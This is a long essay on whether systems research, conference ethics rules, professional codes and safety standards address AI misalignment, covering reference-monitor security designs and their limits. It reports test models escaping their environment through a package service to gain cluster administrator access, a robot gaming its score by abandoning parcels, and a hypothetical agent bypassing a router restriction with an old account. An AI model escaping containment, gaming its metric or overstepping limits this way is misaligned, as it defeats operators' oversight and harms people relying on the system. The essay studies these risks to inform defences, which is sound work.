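Security researchers have a more promising approach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, proposes treating the AI model in an agent the way an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system controls which files a program can open and which machines it can contact. These limits are designed for a program that may try anything, so the system doesn't need to establish that the program is well behaved.

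In this design, a boundary separates the model from everything it might read or change, and the model has to make a request to cross it. A component called a reference monitor checks each request against a written policy and permits or rejects it. The monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them form the trusted computing base, the part that has to work correctly for the rest to be secure. The paper sets out five principles for such systems, all well established in computer security.

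| Principle | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each component only the permissions its task needs | The model can submit jobs but cannot edit the stock database |
| Tamper resistance | Keep the trusted part out of reach of the untrusted part | The model cannot rewrite the policy |
| Complete mediation | Check every request, with no way round | Orders sent through a maintenance tool get the same check |
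| Secure information flow | Control where information goes after someone has read it | Customers' addresses cannot end up in a message to a supplier |
| Human weak link | Allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | Supervisors do not have to approve hundreds of requests a day |

The paper's case rests partly on experience. Researchers have tried for years to make models robust to manipulation, first with image classifiers and then with language models, and determined attackers have kept getting through. Even without an attacker, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and the same model may behave differently from one run to the next. The paper accepts that better training can stop many attacks, but argues against relying on training alone.

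A written policy also has practical advantages. Engineers can explain a refusal by pointing to a rule, and can analyse the rules without waiting for an attack. Removing one permission never restores another, so they can also tighten a policy without undoing earlier protection, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

The rule-breaking in *Unfinished-Bench* provides some independent support, because a monitor would have blocked the action, while a rule in a document works only if the model follows it.

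The paper covers both attackers and misalignment, but gives more attention to attackers. Its security requirements apply whether a forbidden action comes from an outsider, a model's mistake or a misaligned objective, and its threat model "neither assumes nor excludes pre-existing misalignment". However, all eleven of its case studies involve outside attackers. It does not cover how to remove deceptive behaviour from models, or wider questions of existential risk.

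That emphasis affects which of its proposals are useful here. The paper has three research priorities:

- separating instructions from data, so that a model doesn't obey commands hidden in a web page
- turning policies written in ordinary language into formal rules that a monitor can enforce
- tracking where information goes as it passes through a model

Separating instructions from data would do almost nothing about misalignment, because a misaligned model can misbehave without a hidden command. The other two measures would constrain a model regardless of why it misbehaves. Shah and colleagues reached much the same position through research on AI safety.

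### What a monitor would miss

The abandoned vases are a hard case for this approach because a reference monitor only allows or refuses requests, and the model never makes a request about the vases. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that a monitor which can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties in Lamport's sense. "Every parcel eventually leaves" is a liveness property, so such a monitor cannot enforce it. Engineers could instead have the monitor refuse all other jobs once any parcel had waited 22 hours. The model would then have little to do except send for the vase, but it could still do nothing.

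Somebody also has to write that rule, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people intended. This is the same gap between verification and validation, except that the mistake is now in the policy instead of the reward.

Writing policies for agents is harder than writing them for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows roughly what it will do and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent may get a different task every hour, in ordinary language, and discover halfway through that it needs other permissions. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" also depend on context that formal languages express badly. The paper suggests that a translation of such a rule into a formal policy is correct if both permit exactly the same actions in every situation the system can reach, but no program can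 check this directly, because the original rule is ambiguous.

Networking researchers are working on a smaller version of the misalignment problem. Elastispec, a system in the SIGCOMM programme, uses a language model to turn manufacturers' firewall documents into formal rules. It then compares a company's firewall settings with those rules and flags possible violations for a person to check. Firewalls suit this approach because their possible actions are essentially to allow or block traffic. A warehouse manual that asks staff to "handle with care" would be much harder to turn into formal rules.

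The paper argues that security should not rest on a second language model judging each request, because nobody can prove that this model will apply a policy consistently, and an attacker may be able to fool both models. The second model may also share the agent's errors, and so approve actions it should stop, if it comes from the same company or was trained on similar data.

Tracking information is also difficult with language models. An operating system can label a file as confidential and follow it from program to program, but a language model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption is that its output may contain any of it. After a model has read one customer's address, every order it writes has to be labeled "contains customer data". Soon everything has the label, so it no longer separates sensitive output from the rest.

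A more basic objection is that capable models will break out. The best evidence is the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026, since no outsider was directing them. Engineers had cut off the agents' direct internet access but left them a shared service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate between supposedly separate test runs and to reach the internet, and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper responds that mediation was never complete, because the package service could make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf.

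This diagnosis is convincing and tells engineers what to fix, but it is weaker as a defence of the approach, because almost any escape could be described afterwards as a failure to apply the principles fully. Engineers would have to apply them in large, general-purpose systems before an agent finds a gap, which the paper concedes is difficult. In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) urge operating-systems researchers to take on the most extreme version of the task, helping to contain models that could threaten humanity's existence.

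### The 2026 conference programmes

Little of this has reached SIGCOMM, the main networking conference. Its abstracts treat AI mostly as a source of network traffic, and dozens of papers are about moving data faster between the processors that train or run large models. SIGCOMM (2026) lists nine workshops, including three on networks and hardware for AI and, judging by their titles, none on misalignment. SIGCOMM (2026) also requires an ethics statement in every paper, but the abstracts still don't discuss misalignment.

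AI also appears as a tool for running networks. Alibaba Cloud used a system called AIDA for more than a year to diagnose network device failures. It cut the median time to find a cause from 72.6 hours to 1.6 minutes, and 95.4 percent of its diagnoses were right. AIDA's designers made it set out its reasoning so that operators could check it and trust it. Operators who check the reasoning might also notice if a tool had learned to name whichever device let it close a case fastest.

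The paper that comes closest to addressing misalignment describes Aegis, a system that decides where to run jobs in a cluster of AI processors. Aegis learns from experience which placements avoid network congestion, so it could in principle learn a strategy that its operators would dislike. The operators therefore write "contracts" that limit delay, unfairness and congestion. Aegis tries new strategies cautiously and automatically reverses any that breach a contract. On an 80-node cluster, it cut 99th-percentile request delay from 209.6 to 152.4 milliseconds.

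This is a sensible way to run a learning system whose score doesn't cover everything people care about. The warehouse's 24-hour limit could be one such contract. But the abstract presents Aegis as a way to improve performance, and the contracts protect only the quantities operators thought to include.

OSDI 2026 had more on agents. Its sessions included "Agentic AI and LLM Operations", "Sandboxing, Access Control, and Drivers" and "Consensus and Byzantine Fault Tolerance". The word "alignment" occurs in two titles, one about comparing computations bit by bit and the other about managing memory on phones. USENIX's *Message from the OSDI ’26 Program Co-Chairs* (2026) reports 669 submissions, more than twice any previous year's total, of which the conference accepted at least a fifth. With that many papers, one or two could easily be about misalignment without mentioning it in their titles.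 Prates and colleagues' searches for ethics terms showed how much titles leave out. The absence of misalignment from SIGCOMM's abstracts is therefore better evidence than its absence from OSDI's titles, though a paper can also discuss misalignment in its text but not in its abstract.

### What systems researchers mean by ethics

Systems researchers have a forum for discussing the social effects of their work. The HotEthics *Workshop on Ethical Systems and Architecture Design* (2026) took place in March alongside ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture, programming languages and operating systems. Four of its ten talks were about energy, carbon or biodegradable materials. The others included one each on supply chains, computing with encrypted data, fairness in scheduling AI workloads, and finding bugs in software for graphics processors.

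The call for papers was similar. It listed topics including environmental impact, access for poorer and rural communities, bias, privacy and security, but did not mention misalignment. One item, "long-term societal impact", was broad enough to include it, and one of the three panellists, Sarah Cen, studies AI accountability.

Their priorities make sense, because a chip designer has direct influence over how much electricity a data centre uses and almost none over the goals a language model learns. Ten talks at a workshop mainly for hardware and systems researchers are weak evidence about networking researchers. But they do suggest that when the researchers at this workshop consider the harm their work could do, they think first of how a system working as intended could harm other people.

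The next day, the same conference hosted AgenticOS's *The 1st Workshop on Operating Systems Design for AI Agents* (2026). Its organisers argued that processes, files and other basic parts of an operating system were never meant for software that plans and acts for itself. One of the two best papers covered controlling the computing resources that agents use, and the other covered redesigning operating-system interfaces for them. In their closing slides, the organisers told participants that agents "don't just need better models, they need better operating systems", and misaligned agents would be another reason to improve operating systems.

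## What do conferences require authors to say about harm?

None of eight leading conferences in robotics, networking and distributed systems requires authors to consider whether their system might pursue aims nobody intended. The networking conferences mostly ask whether conducting the research harmed anyone. One robotics conference asks how a method can fail, and the two main operating-systems conferences ask neither question in their calls for papers. A paper submitted to these conferences therefore may not show whether its author has thought about misalignment or even heard of it.

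### Harm during research and harm afterwards

Research can cause harm while it is being carried out. For example, a university team might test the warehouse robot among workers who never agreed to take part, and it might knock one of them over. Research can also cause harm later through what it makes possible. Even if the test goes well, the team might publish its method, and a year later a company might use it on robots that abandon customers' vases.

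Research ethics rules grew largely out of medicine and mainly protect the people involved in a study. University ethics boards check consent, privacy and risks to participants. Under US federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

Misalignment usually does its harm after somebody deploys the system. But OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to be a target. A rule about risks to bystanders during research would cover an experiment like that, but it would not cover harm after deployment, as with the vases.

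### What the conferences ask

SIGCOMM requires a statement about ethical issues in the main body of every paper, and may reject papers without one. ACM SIGCOMM's *Submission Instructions* for 2026 supply a sentence for authors to use where it fits: "This work does not raise any ethical issues." Authors have to write more if they study people or handle sensitive data, such as records of internet traffic. They also need informed consent if they put other people at risk, which would apply to a team that released AI agents onto the live internet. A paper on the warehouse's network would involve none of this, so its authors could just copy the supplied sentence. ACM SIGCOMM's *Camera-Ready Instructions* require a statement in the final version too.

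ACM IMC, a conference on measuring the internet, requires an appendix headed "Ethics" and accepts the same sentence. Its guidelines add that ethical questions may be "wide-ranging and not necessarily limited to direct effects". Of the networking rules, this one most clearly encourages authors to think about harm after publication, but it doesn't require them to. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) for NSDI, a conference on networked systems, encourages an ethics subsection when a study involves users or their data. Authors must also attest that they followed their institution's ethical standards. NINeS, a networking conference planned for 2027, asks for the same attestation.

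The robotics conferences differ more. CoRL, the Conference on Robot Learning, tells authors to include a section on limitations that describes failure modes and how future work might address them. A robot that raises its score by skipping parcels has a failure mode, so this rule comes closest to requiring authors to discuss misalignment. But authors can only describe failures they notice, and a team that measures only throughput will see this robot as a success. Unlike IMC's appendix, the section also counts towards the page limit, which is eight pages at CoRL, so each sentence about failures leaves less space for results.

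Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) lists "Causing Harm" alongside plagiarism and made-up data in its 2027 call. The clause covers the treatment of human participants, including surveillance and deception, as well as avoidable injury to animals and excessive environmental damage. It does not cover a robot that injures someone in a warehouse years later. ICRA does not ask for a statement on ethics, limitations or impact on its 2027 author page, *Important Information on Technical Papers*.

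Neither do the calls for the two main operating-systems conferences, SOSP and OSDI. USENIX's *OSDI '27 Call for Papers* describes the meeting as a forum for the "implications of systems software" as well as its design, but doesn't require authors to discuss them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), included in the last row of the table for comparison, asks for more than any of the eight.

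| Conference | Ethics statement | Limitations | Societal impact | Authors' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM SIGCOMM 2026 | Required; one sentence may be enough | No rule | No rule | References submitted for checking |
| ACM IMC 2026 | Required appendix; one sentence may be enough | No rule | Authors encouraged to look beyond direct effects | Disclosure required |
| USENIX NSDI '27 | Encouraged for studies of users or their data | No rule | No rule | Authors attest that people wrote most of the text |
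| CoRL 2026 | No rule | Section required, with failure modes | No rule | Disclosure required |
| RSS 2027 | No statement, but a clause on harm | No rule | No rule | Disclosure encouraged |
| ICRA 2027 | No rule | No rule | No rule | Disclosure required |
| SOSP 2026 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule in the call |
| USENIX OSDI '27 | No rule | No rule | No rule | Largely AI-written text forbidden; coding agents disclosed |
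| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist question on its code of ethics | Checklist question | Checklist question | Disclosure if AI is an important part of the method |

### Policies that apply anyway

Authors have obligations even when a call for papers doesn't mention any. ACM, the computing society behind SIGCOMM, IMC and SOSP, has a policy on research with human participants that covers all its publications. Violating it may lead to retraction, according to the *Important Dates* page for HRI 2027, a conference on human-robot interaction. IEEE publishes the papers from ICRA, IROS and the Conference on Decision and Control, the main meeting for control engineers. It requires authors who study people or animals to report whether an ethics board approved the work.

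These policies fill many of the gaps in the ethics column, but they apply only to research with participants. A control engineer who proves a theorem about braking robots has nothing to report under them, and neither does a systems researcher who tests a scheduler on made-up jobs.

The last column of the table is much fuller because conferences have recently had trouble with AI-written papers. SIGCOMM and IMC now collect each paper's references in a separate file to catch ones that AI tools invented. CoRL rejects papers that cite nonexistent works. ICRA's *Final Paper Submission Instructions* for 2026 stated that IEEE policy forbade using AI to generate text or references, and that the organisers would screen every accepted paper. ICRA's author page for 2027 instead asks authors to disclose their use of AI. HRI follows ACM's rules and adds none of its own.

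So organisers can change their requirements within a year when AI causes them a problem. No similar rule exists for misalignment, perhaps partly because invented references embarrass the conference itself, while a misaligned robot would do its damage later and somewhere else.

OSDI's rule about coding agents goes a little further because it covers the system as well as the prose. If Tang and colleagues submitted their warehouse planner there, they would have to disclose that AI agents rewrote it and explain what they learned from its design. They wouldn't have to examine whether the agents had increased throughput by making some parcels wait longer, although they raised that kind of possibility without any such rule.

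### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS tried a much stronger rule in 2020, requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering possible good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their mean length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest were two words long ("Not applicable"), and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337.

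About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed. Ashurst and colleagues judged many short statements by hand and counted 45 of the 74 ambiguous ones as opt-outs. The rate would have been 7 percent if they had counted none of the 74, and 11 percent if they had counted all of them. Opting out was most common in theory (25 percent) and optimisation (24 percent), and rarest in papers on applications (2 percent) or on the social aspects of machine learning (1 percent). Control theory and the theory of distributed systems are also highly mathematical, so a similar rule might get many opt-outs there too, although three quarters of the NeurIPS theory papers did include some kind of statement.

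The statements tended to be positive. On average, they used "positive" or a synonym 4.6 times and "negative" or a synonym 3.6 times, and words like "strength" appeared about twice as often as words like "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure of tone, but authors have a reason to play down the harm their work might do. Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common topics, and "robots" was one of the most frequent words about applications. Ashurst and colleagues didn't count discussions of misalignment, and "safety" could refer to many other things.

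After one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which is still compulsory. Its organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom about where to discuss effects on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and give a short reason. One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward candour about possible harm.

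The conference's code of ethics also has separate headings for harm from the research process and harm from the research's consequences. Under the second, authors should consider whether their technology could hurt people through direct use, side effects or misuse. The code bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. None of the robotics rules in the table has such a clause, even though roboticists have campaigned against autonomous weapons.

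Misalignment fits awkwardly into the checklist. The guidance, which Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ONTOPLAN*, reprint with their answers, describes three situations in which harm might arise:

- The technology works correctly and people use it as intended.
- People use it as intended, but it gives incorrect results.
- People misuse it.

Accidents and deliberate misuse fit this list easily. The robot that skips vases to raise its score is harder to place, because it works correctly by the measure its developers chose but not by the one its owner cares about. An author already thinking about that problem could discuss it under either of the first two headings, but the list wouldn't prompt other authors to consider it.

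### How robot papers answer

ONTOPLAN plans tasks for household robots. Language-model agents turn a person's request into formal goals, and a conventional planner works out the steps. In simulated homes it completed 89 percent of 150 tasks, compared with 27 percent for the better of two rival systems. Nam and colleagues answered the impact question "not applicable", saying they had run only simulations.

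That answer is reasonable under a checklist that makes allowances for basic research, but the paper's subject is close to misalignment. In one task, a person wants to air the house and asks the robot to open every closed door except the one to the home office. If the agents left out the exception, the planner could correctly solve the problem it was given and still open the office door. Nam and colleagues scored each plan against conditions that the system never saw, which would catch this mistake. They were testing for a gap between what a person meant and what the machine pursued, yet they had nothing to report about impact.

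*CSO* (2026), a paper on improving robots' skills, answers "yes" and points to an appendix on the benefits of more reliable robots, the remaining physical risks, the checks needed before deployment and the cost of computing. The word "alignment" in its subtitle refers to distributions of skills, not anyone's intentions, so a search for the term would count the paper by mistake.

*CSO* included experiments on real robots, which may explain why its answer differs from ONTOPLAN's. But *PACE* (2026) also used real robots and answers "no", even though its explanation says that people might deploy more capable robots without proper safety controls. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), on robots that handle objects, answers "not applicable" because "There is no societal impact of the work performed." That wording comes directly from the checklist's definition of "not applicable".

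*MV-WAM* (2026) has the fullest discussion, in an appendix on broader impact. The appendix covers damage by robots that meet unfamiliar objects or people, the loss of manual jobs, and the difficulty of deciding who is accountable when something fails. It calls for human oversight, clear limits on what the robot may do, and ways to monitor the robot and step in. Those precautions would also help against misalignment, although the appendix is mostly about robots that make mistakes in new surroundings.

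Five papers are too few to show how common each kind of answer is, but they do show that the answer on the form is a poor guide to what the researchers have thought about. *PACE* answers "no" but includes more about harm with its answer than *Semantics-to-Contact*, which answers "not applicable". The paper most concerned with what people mean by their instructions is one of the two that answered "not applicable".

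### Do required statements change anything?

The best recent evidence comes from computer security, a neighbouring field. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied ethics procedures at the four leading security conferences. They analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers.

The interviewees described four sets of goals for these procedures:

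1. preventing harm to the outside world
2. raising awareness and building shared norms in the research community
3. guiding and educating individual researchers
4. protecting the field's reputation, and sometimes its organisers from legal trouble

Awareness and guidance matter most for misalignment. A conference can reject a study that mistreated its participants, but it would rarely have grounds to reject a paper because someone might later give the robot a badly designed reward function.

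USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for all papers in 2025. More than half of the interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that such sections help them reflect on their research. One had thought about ethics more for that conference than for any other, and now uses those reflections as a starting point for later papers. The main argument for requiring the sections from everyone, as one interviewee put it, is that the papers with the most ethical problems come from people who don't realise ethics applies to them. A voluntary rule would miss those people, and probably also engineers who have never heard of misalignment, since they wouldn't know to write about it.

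The rule also had drawbacks. In its first submission round, the conference rejected more than 20 percent of papers, mainly because they had no ethics section. One programme chair reported that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Another interviewee compared the policy to strict password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

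This study is better at showing how a rule can work or fail than at showing how often. Twenty people are too few to give reliable percentages, and those who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Hantke and colleagues also searched the four conferences' papers for ethics-related words. Such words were almost absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3 percent of papers. That was before any of the four conferences required a section from everyone, so interest can grow a long way without a universal rule. Part of the growth may simply reflect more studies involving people, and the conferences were already mentioning ethics in their calls. (How networking came to adopt its own rule is a separate story.)

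### The case against compulsory statements

Some objections are about whether it is fair to make every author write an ethics section because of a handful of bad studies. Six interviewees thought that certain work, such as cryptography, doesn't need a full discussion of ethics, and two doubted that the benefits justified the effort, because few papers had ever raised serious concerns. Fairness is a weak objection to SIGCOMM's rule, which requires only one sentence from most authors. But that sentence gives readers almost no information, because when nearly every paper contains it, they can't distinguish authors who considered the question from those who pasted in the answer.

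Lack of expertise is a bigger problem. A specialist in network congestion knows little about how society will use a faster network, and may write something vague or wrong. Researchers in the security study repeatedly asked for guidance and real examples. They also complained that conferences changed their rules from year to year.

The statement also comes too late for anyone to choose a different reward or record how long each parcel waited. Authors write it after the experiments are over, and reviewers don't see it until then.

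Hantke and colleagues still recommend a compulsory ethics section with clear exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about who the work affects, how it affects them, what the authors did to reduce harm and why they went ahead. Those who found nothing to discuss could certify that instead. This seems a sensible compromise for ethics in general, but it would probably do little for misalignment, because authors who haven't considered how their system could be misaligned will conclude that it harms nobody.

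A narrower question might work better. CoRL could ask authors to state in the limitations section whether their system ever raised its score in a way they didn't want, and how they checked. A roboticist can answer that from recordings and logs, without predicting effects on society or knowing the word "misalignment". Some authors would still write "no" without checking, but a description of how they checked is harder to copy from another paper.

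A robotics conference could easily test the effect of the question by putting it to a random half of its authors. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process. Readers who didn't know which authors had received the question would then judge whether each paper discussed unintended behaviour. If the question raised the share of papers that did from 5 to 15 percent, about 140 papers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

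A positive result would show only that authors write about unintended behaviour when someone asks. To find out whether they also build their robots differently, a conference would have to ask them before the experiments start. Security researchers have proposed that teams register their plans for review in advance, as medical researchers do. RSS may find this easier, because for 2027 it will review a short version of each paper while the experiments are still preliminary or missing, and then send the successful authors a list of what to add. Its reviewers could then ask for a count of abandoned parcels while the team still had time to change the reward.

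## Do professional codes and safety standards cover misalignment?

Professional codes and safety standards cover much of the harm that misalignment could do, but they rarely treat misalignment as a separate problem. The codes require engineers to report risks and stay within their competence, but engineers must judge for themselves whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a risk. Most of the standards apply to a system with the wrong goal only if it could injure someone, so they would protect a warehouse worker but wouldn't address the abandoned vases.

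### The codes in force

Three American bodies publish the best-known codes. IEEE's members include many roboticists, control engineers and network engineers. ACM covers computing, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers. All three codes are older than today's AI agents. The copy of the IEEE code hosted by Idaho State University includes revisions up to June 2020, and the code doesn't seem to have changed since. ACM's council adopted its code in June 2018. NSPE's history of its code (NSPE, 2026) lists no change after 2019, when NSPE added a rule about treating people with dignity.

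IEEE's *Code of Ethics* commits members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* has almost the same wording. The IEEE code mentions AI once, in a commitment to improve public understanding of emerging technologies, "including intelligent systems", a phrase the IEEE board added in 2017. This commitment doesn't affect how anyone builds AI. The NSPE code doesn't mention AI.

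ACM's (2018) *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* goes further by calling for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. A system whose future risks are not reliably predictable requires frequent reassessment of those risks, "or it should not be deployed". The code also says that people can cause harm while carrying out their assigned duties, and it requires careful analysis of the "emergent properties" of systems.

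ACM's introduction gives the example of a reading app that can enlarge text for people with poor sight, as its requirements demand, but whose instructions for doing so are in a tiny font. ACM calls this "an ethical failure, although it meets the technical requirement". The same gap between requirement and need left the vases on the shelf in the warehouse example, although the app isn't misaligned, because it has no aims.

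The newest text is the British *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), from the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering. It has a new fifth principle, on responsibility for the future of technology. Under this principle, engineers should "consider fully the risks and ethical implications" of AI and of technologies with autonomous capabilities, as far as is reasonably practicable. They should also anticipate "emergent consequences and potential for misuse". Misalignment would come under emergent consequences, but the principle doesn't name it.

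### An agent that bypassed a restriction

Suppose a network engineer at an internet provider tests an AI agent that relieves congestion by changing router settings. She tells it not to change the routers that carry emergency calls. In 3 of 200 test runs, it uses an old maintenance account to change them anyway, and the congestion clears faster. No calls fail, because the tests run on a copy of the network. Her manager wants the agent working on the real network by Monday, and she has to decide whether to allow it.

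| Code | What it requires of her | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | Whether three harmless bypasses are such a factor |
| ACM | Report signs of risk, and reassess often or don't deploy | How often, and what result should stop the deployment |
| NSPE | Notify the employer or client and any appropriate authority if someone overrules her and life or property is in danger | What she owes if she agrees with her manager |
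| UK statement | Consider the risks of AI fully and take proportionate precautions | What is proportionate |

Under the IEEE code, she would probably have to tell her manager about the bypasses. Members must also be honest and realistic in their claims, so she couldn't assure the emergency services that the agent keeps to its limits. But the code doesn't clearly forbid her to switch the agent on once she has disclosed the problem.

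The ACM code is more demanding. She must report any signs of risk that might cause harm, and if her managers do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". ACM also warns that misguided reports can do harm, so she should investigate the bypasses carefully first. Those in charge of systems that become part of society's infrastructure have further duties, including monitoring how people come to depend on them. Where no suitable standards of care exist, computing professionals must make sure somebody develops them. During the drafting, an article in Communications of the ACM explained that the code's rule on harm refers readers to this principle on infrastructure to encourage deeper analysis of systems such as machine learning.

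NSPE's rule on danger to life or property has the clearest trigger, but it applies only when somebody overrules the engineer's judgment. If she dismisses the bypasses herself, nobody has overruled her, and only the general duty to protect the public applies.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a risk. Suppose the agent makes 40 changes a day on the real network and bypasses the restriction in 1.5 percent of them, as it did in testing. The chance of at least one bypass in the first week is 1 − 0.985²⁸⁰, or more than 98 percent. If she deleted the maintenance account and saw no bypasses in another 200 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The codes don't specify how many clean runs would be enough.

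"Competence" is just as hard to apply, because the engineer knows a great deal about routing and little about AI agents. The NSPE code allows engineers to accept work only when they are qualified "in the specific technical fields involved". She is qualified if that means networks, but if it includes predicting what an agent will do, hardly anybody is qualified and most deployments would break the rule. The IEEE and ACM codes allow for missing expertise if the engineer discloses it. An IEEE member may take on a task without the training after fully disclosing "pertinent limitations". An ACM member must tell the employer about the missing expertise, and the employer can then give her time to learn, bring in someone else or drop the project.

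Members of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers have a wider duty. The institution revised its code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI, and members must now ensure that anyone they supervise is also competent, according to the institution's summary. The rule is presumably about people, but extending it to AI agents would be useful. Civil engineering is outside the four fields, though, and the router engineer's institution may have no such rule.

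An engineer who knows about misalignment would see the bypasses as evidence about what the agent is pursuing, and would expect it to look for another route once the account is gone. Without that knowledge, she could file them as an access-control bug, fix it and believe that she has followed all four codes.

### Who has to follow them

A professional code binds the members of the body that publishes it. ACM had nearly 100,000 members when its code came out in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. ACM can also enforce the code against people who belong only to one of its special interest groups, such as SIGCOMM, but not against network engineers who belong to neither ACM nor one of these groups.

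The penalties mostly affect a person's standing in the society. SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, lists bans from events, awards and elected positions, some for life. IEEE's (2022) bylaws provide for expulsion, suspension, censure and loss of a membership grade. Anyone can report an IEEE member anonymously, and IEEE SA's *Participant Behavior Individual Method* explains that reports can also concern non-members who take part in IEEE activities. These penalties could hurt a professor who organises conferences, but a network engineer could lose her membership and still keep working.

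A licensing board can do more, because it can stop someone from practising. US states license engineers and adopt their own codes of conduct, which overlap with NSPE's, according to NSPE's *More Ethics Resources*. But many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products or systems, and software companies seldom require a licence, so most engineers in the four fields never need one. A licence matters most to people who offer engineering services to the public, such as bridge designers.

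The British system is similar. Registered engineers commit to their institution's code of conduct, and the Engineering Council intends its statement to form the core of those codes. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, which many electrical and control engineers join, can investigate and sanction members under its *Disciplinary Regulations* (2024). But most engineering jobs in Britain don't require registration, and the 2026 statement calls its contents principles, not rules.

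### Does reading a code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether the ACM code affects what developers say they would do. The participants were 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The other half were told only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

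Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from posts on a programmers' forum or from an older study of business students, and covered subjects such as collecting users' data, poor code and honesty with customers. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests.

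The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The largest gap among the professionals was in a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71 percent of those who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others. But the team made 22 comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one gap of that size about two times in five.

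The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the groups would have had to differ by about 27 percentage points on a single dilemma for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, before any correction for multiple comparisons. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might give significant results. They also measured intentions, not behaviour, and real decisions usually offer more options than the two in each dilemma.

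Participants in the comparison group had just read that their company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general reminder about ethics. A code could still do some good compared with no reminder. It might also help in ways that a questionnaire can't detect, such as by giving an engineer something to cite when she refuses an order.

Earlier research in other professions gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present and two that found no significant effect. One of the two, by Cleek and Leonard in 1998, was the experiment that McNamara and colleagues were replicating with software developers.

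A news story had a clearer effect than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write software that cheats a test, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. The researchers didn't assign anyone to read about Volkswagen, so the students who recognised the case may have been more interested in ethics to begin with. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 said they would write the software.

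None of the dilemmas involved AI, and the ACM clause on machine learning is more specific than most of the code. But only 39 of the 105 professionals knew before the study that ACM had a code of ethics, and the clause can't have much influence on those who didn't.

### When does a standard treat a wrong aim as a hazard?

Safety standards have more practical force than professional codes, although they are voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer requires them. They set out what engineers must analyse, build, test and document. Most define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm mainly as injury. A system that works as built but pursues the wrong aim therefore counts as a hazard if doing so could hurt someone.

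| Standard | Subject | Wrong aim that endangers people | Abandoned vases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Covered as a danger to guard against | No |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in road vehicles' electronics | Arguable | No |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicle hazards that need no fault | Yes | No |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Yes | Unlikely |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Yes, whatever the cause | No |
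| IEEE 7000 | Ethical values in system design | Yes, if someone raises it | Yes, if someone raises it |

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and many industries have their own versions of it. It distinguishes the equipment and its ordinary controls from the safety functions that prevent accidents. In a warehouse where a language model directs a robot arm, the model would belong to the ordinary controls, and a device that stops the arm when someone comes close would be a safety function. The device has to work whether a faulty sensor or a misaligned model sent the arm towards the worker.

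The standard also limits how far engineers may trust the ordinary controls. Unless they develop those controls to safety requirements, they can't claim a rate of dangerous failures below one per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of continuous running. So a team couldn't leave out the protective device because its language model seems well behaved. This rule is much like the security researchers' proposal to treat the model as untrusted, but it comes from engineers who weren't thinking about misalignment.

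IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in design or specification and recur in every copy. Misalignment resembles a systematic failure. But the standard's methods for preventing systematic failures apply to safety functions, so it doesn't require anyone to examine a model's training reward unless the model itself performs a safety function. The 2010 edition also discourages using AI to correct faults in all but the least critical safety functions.

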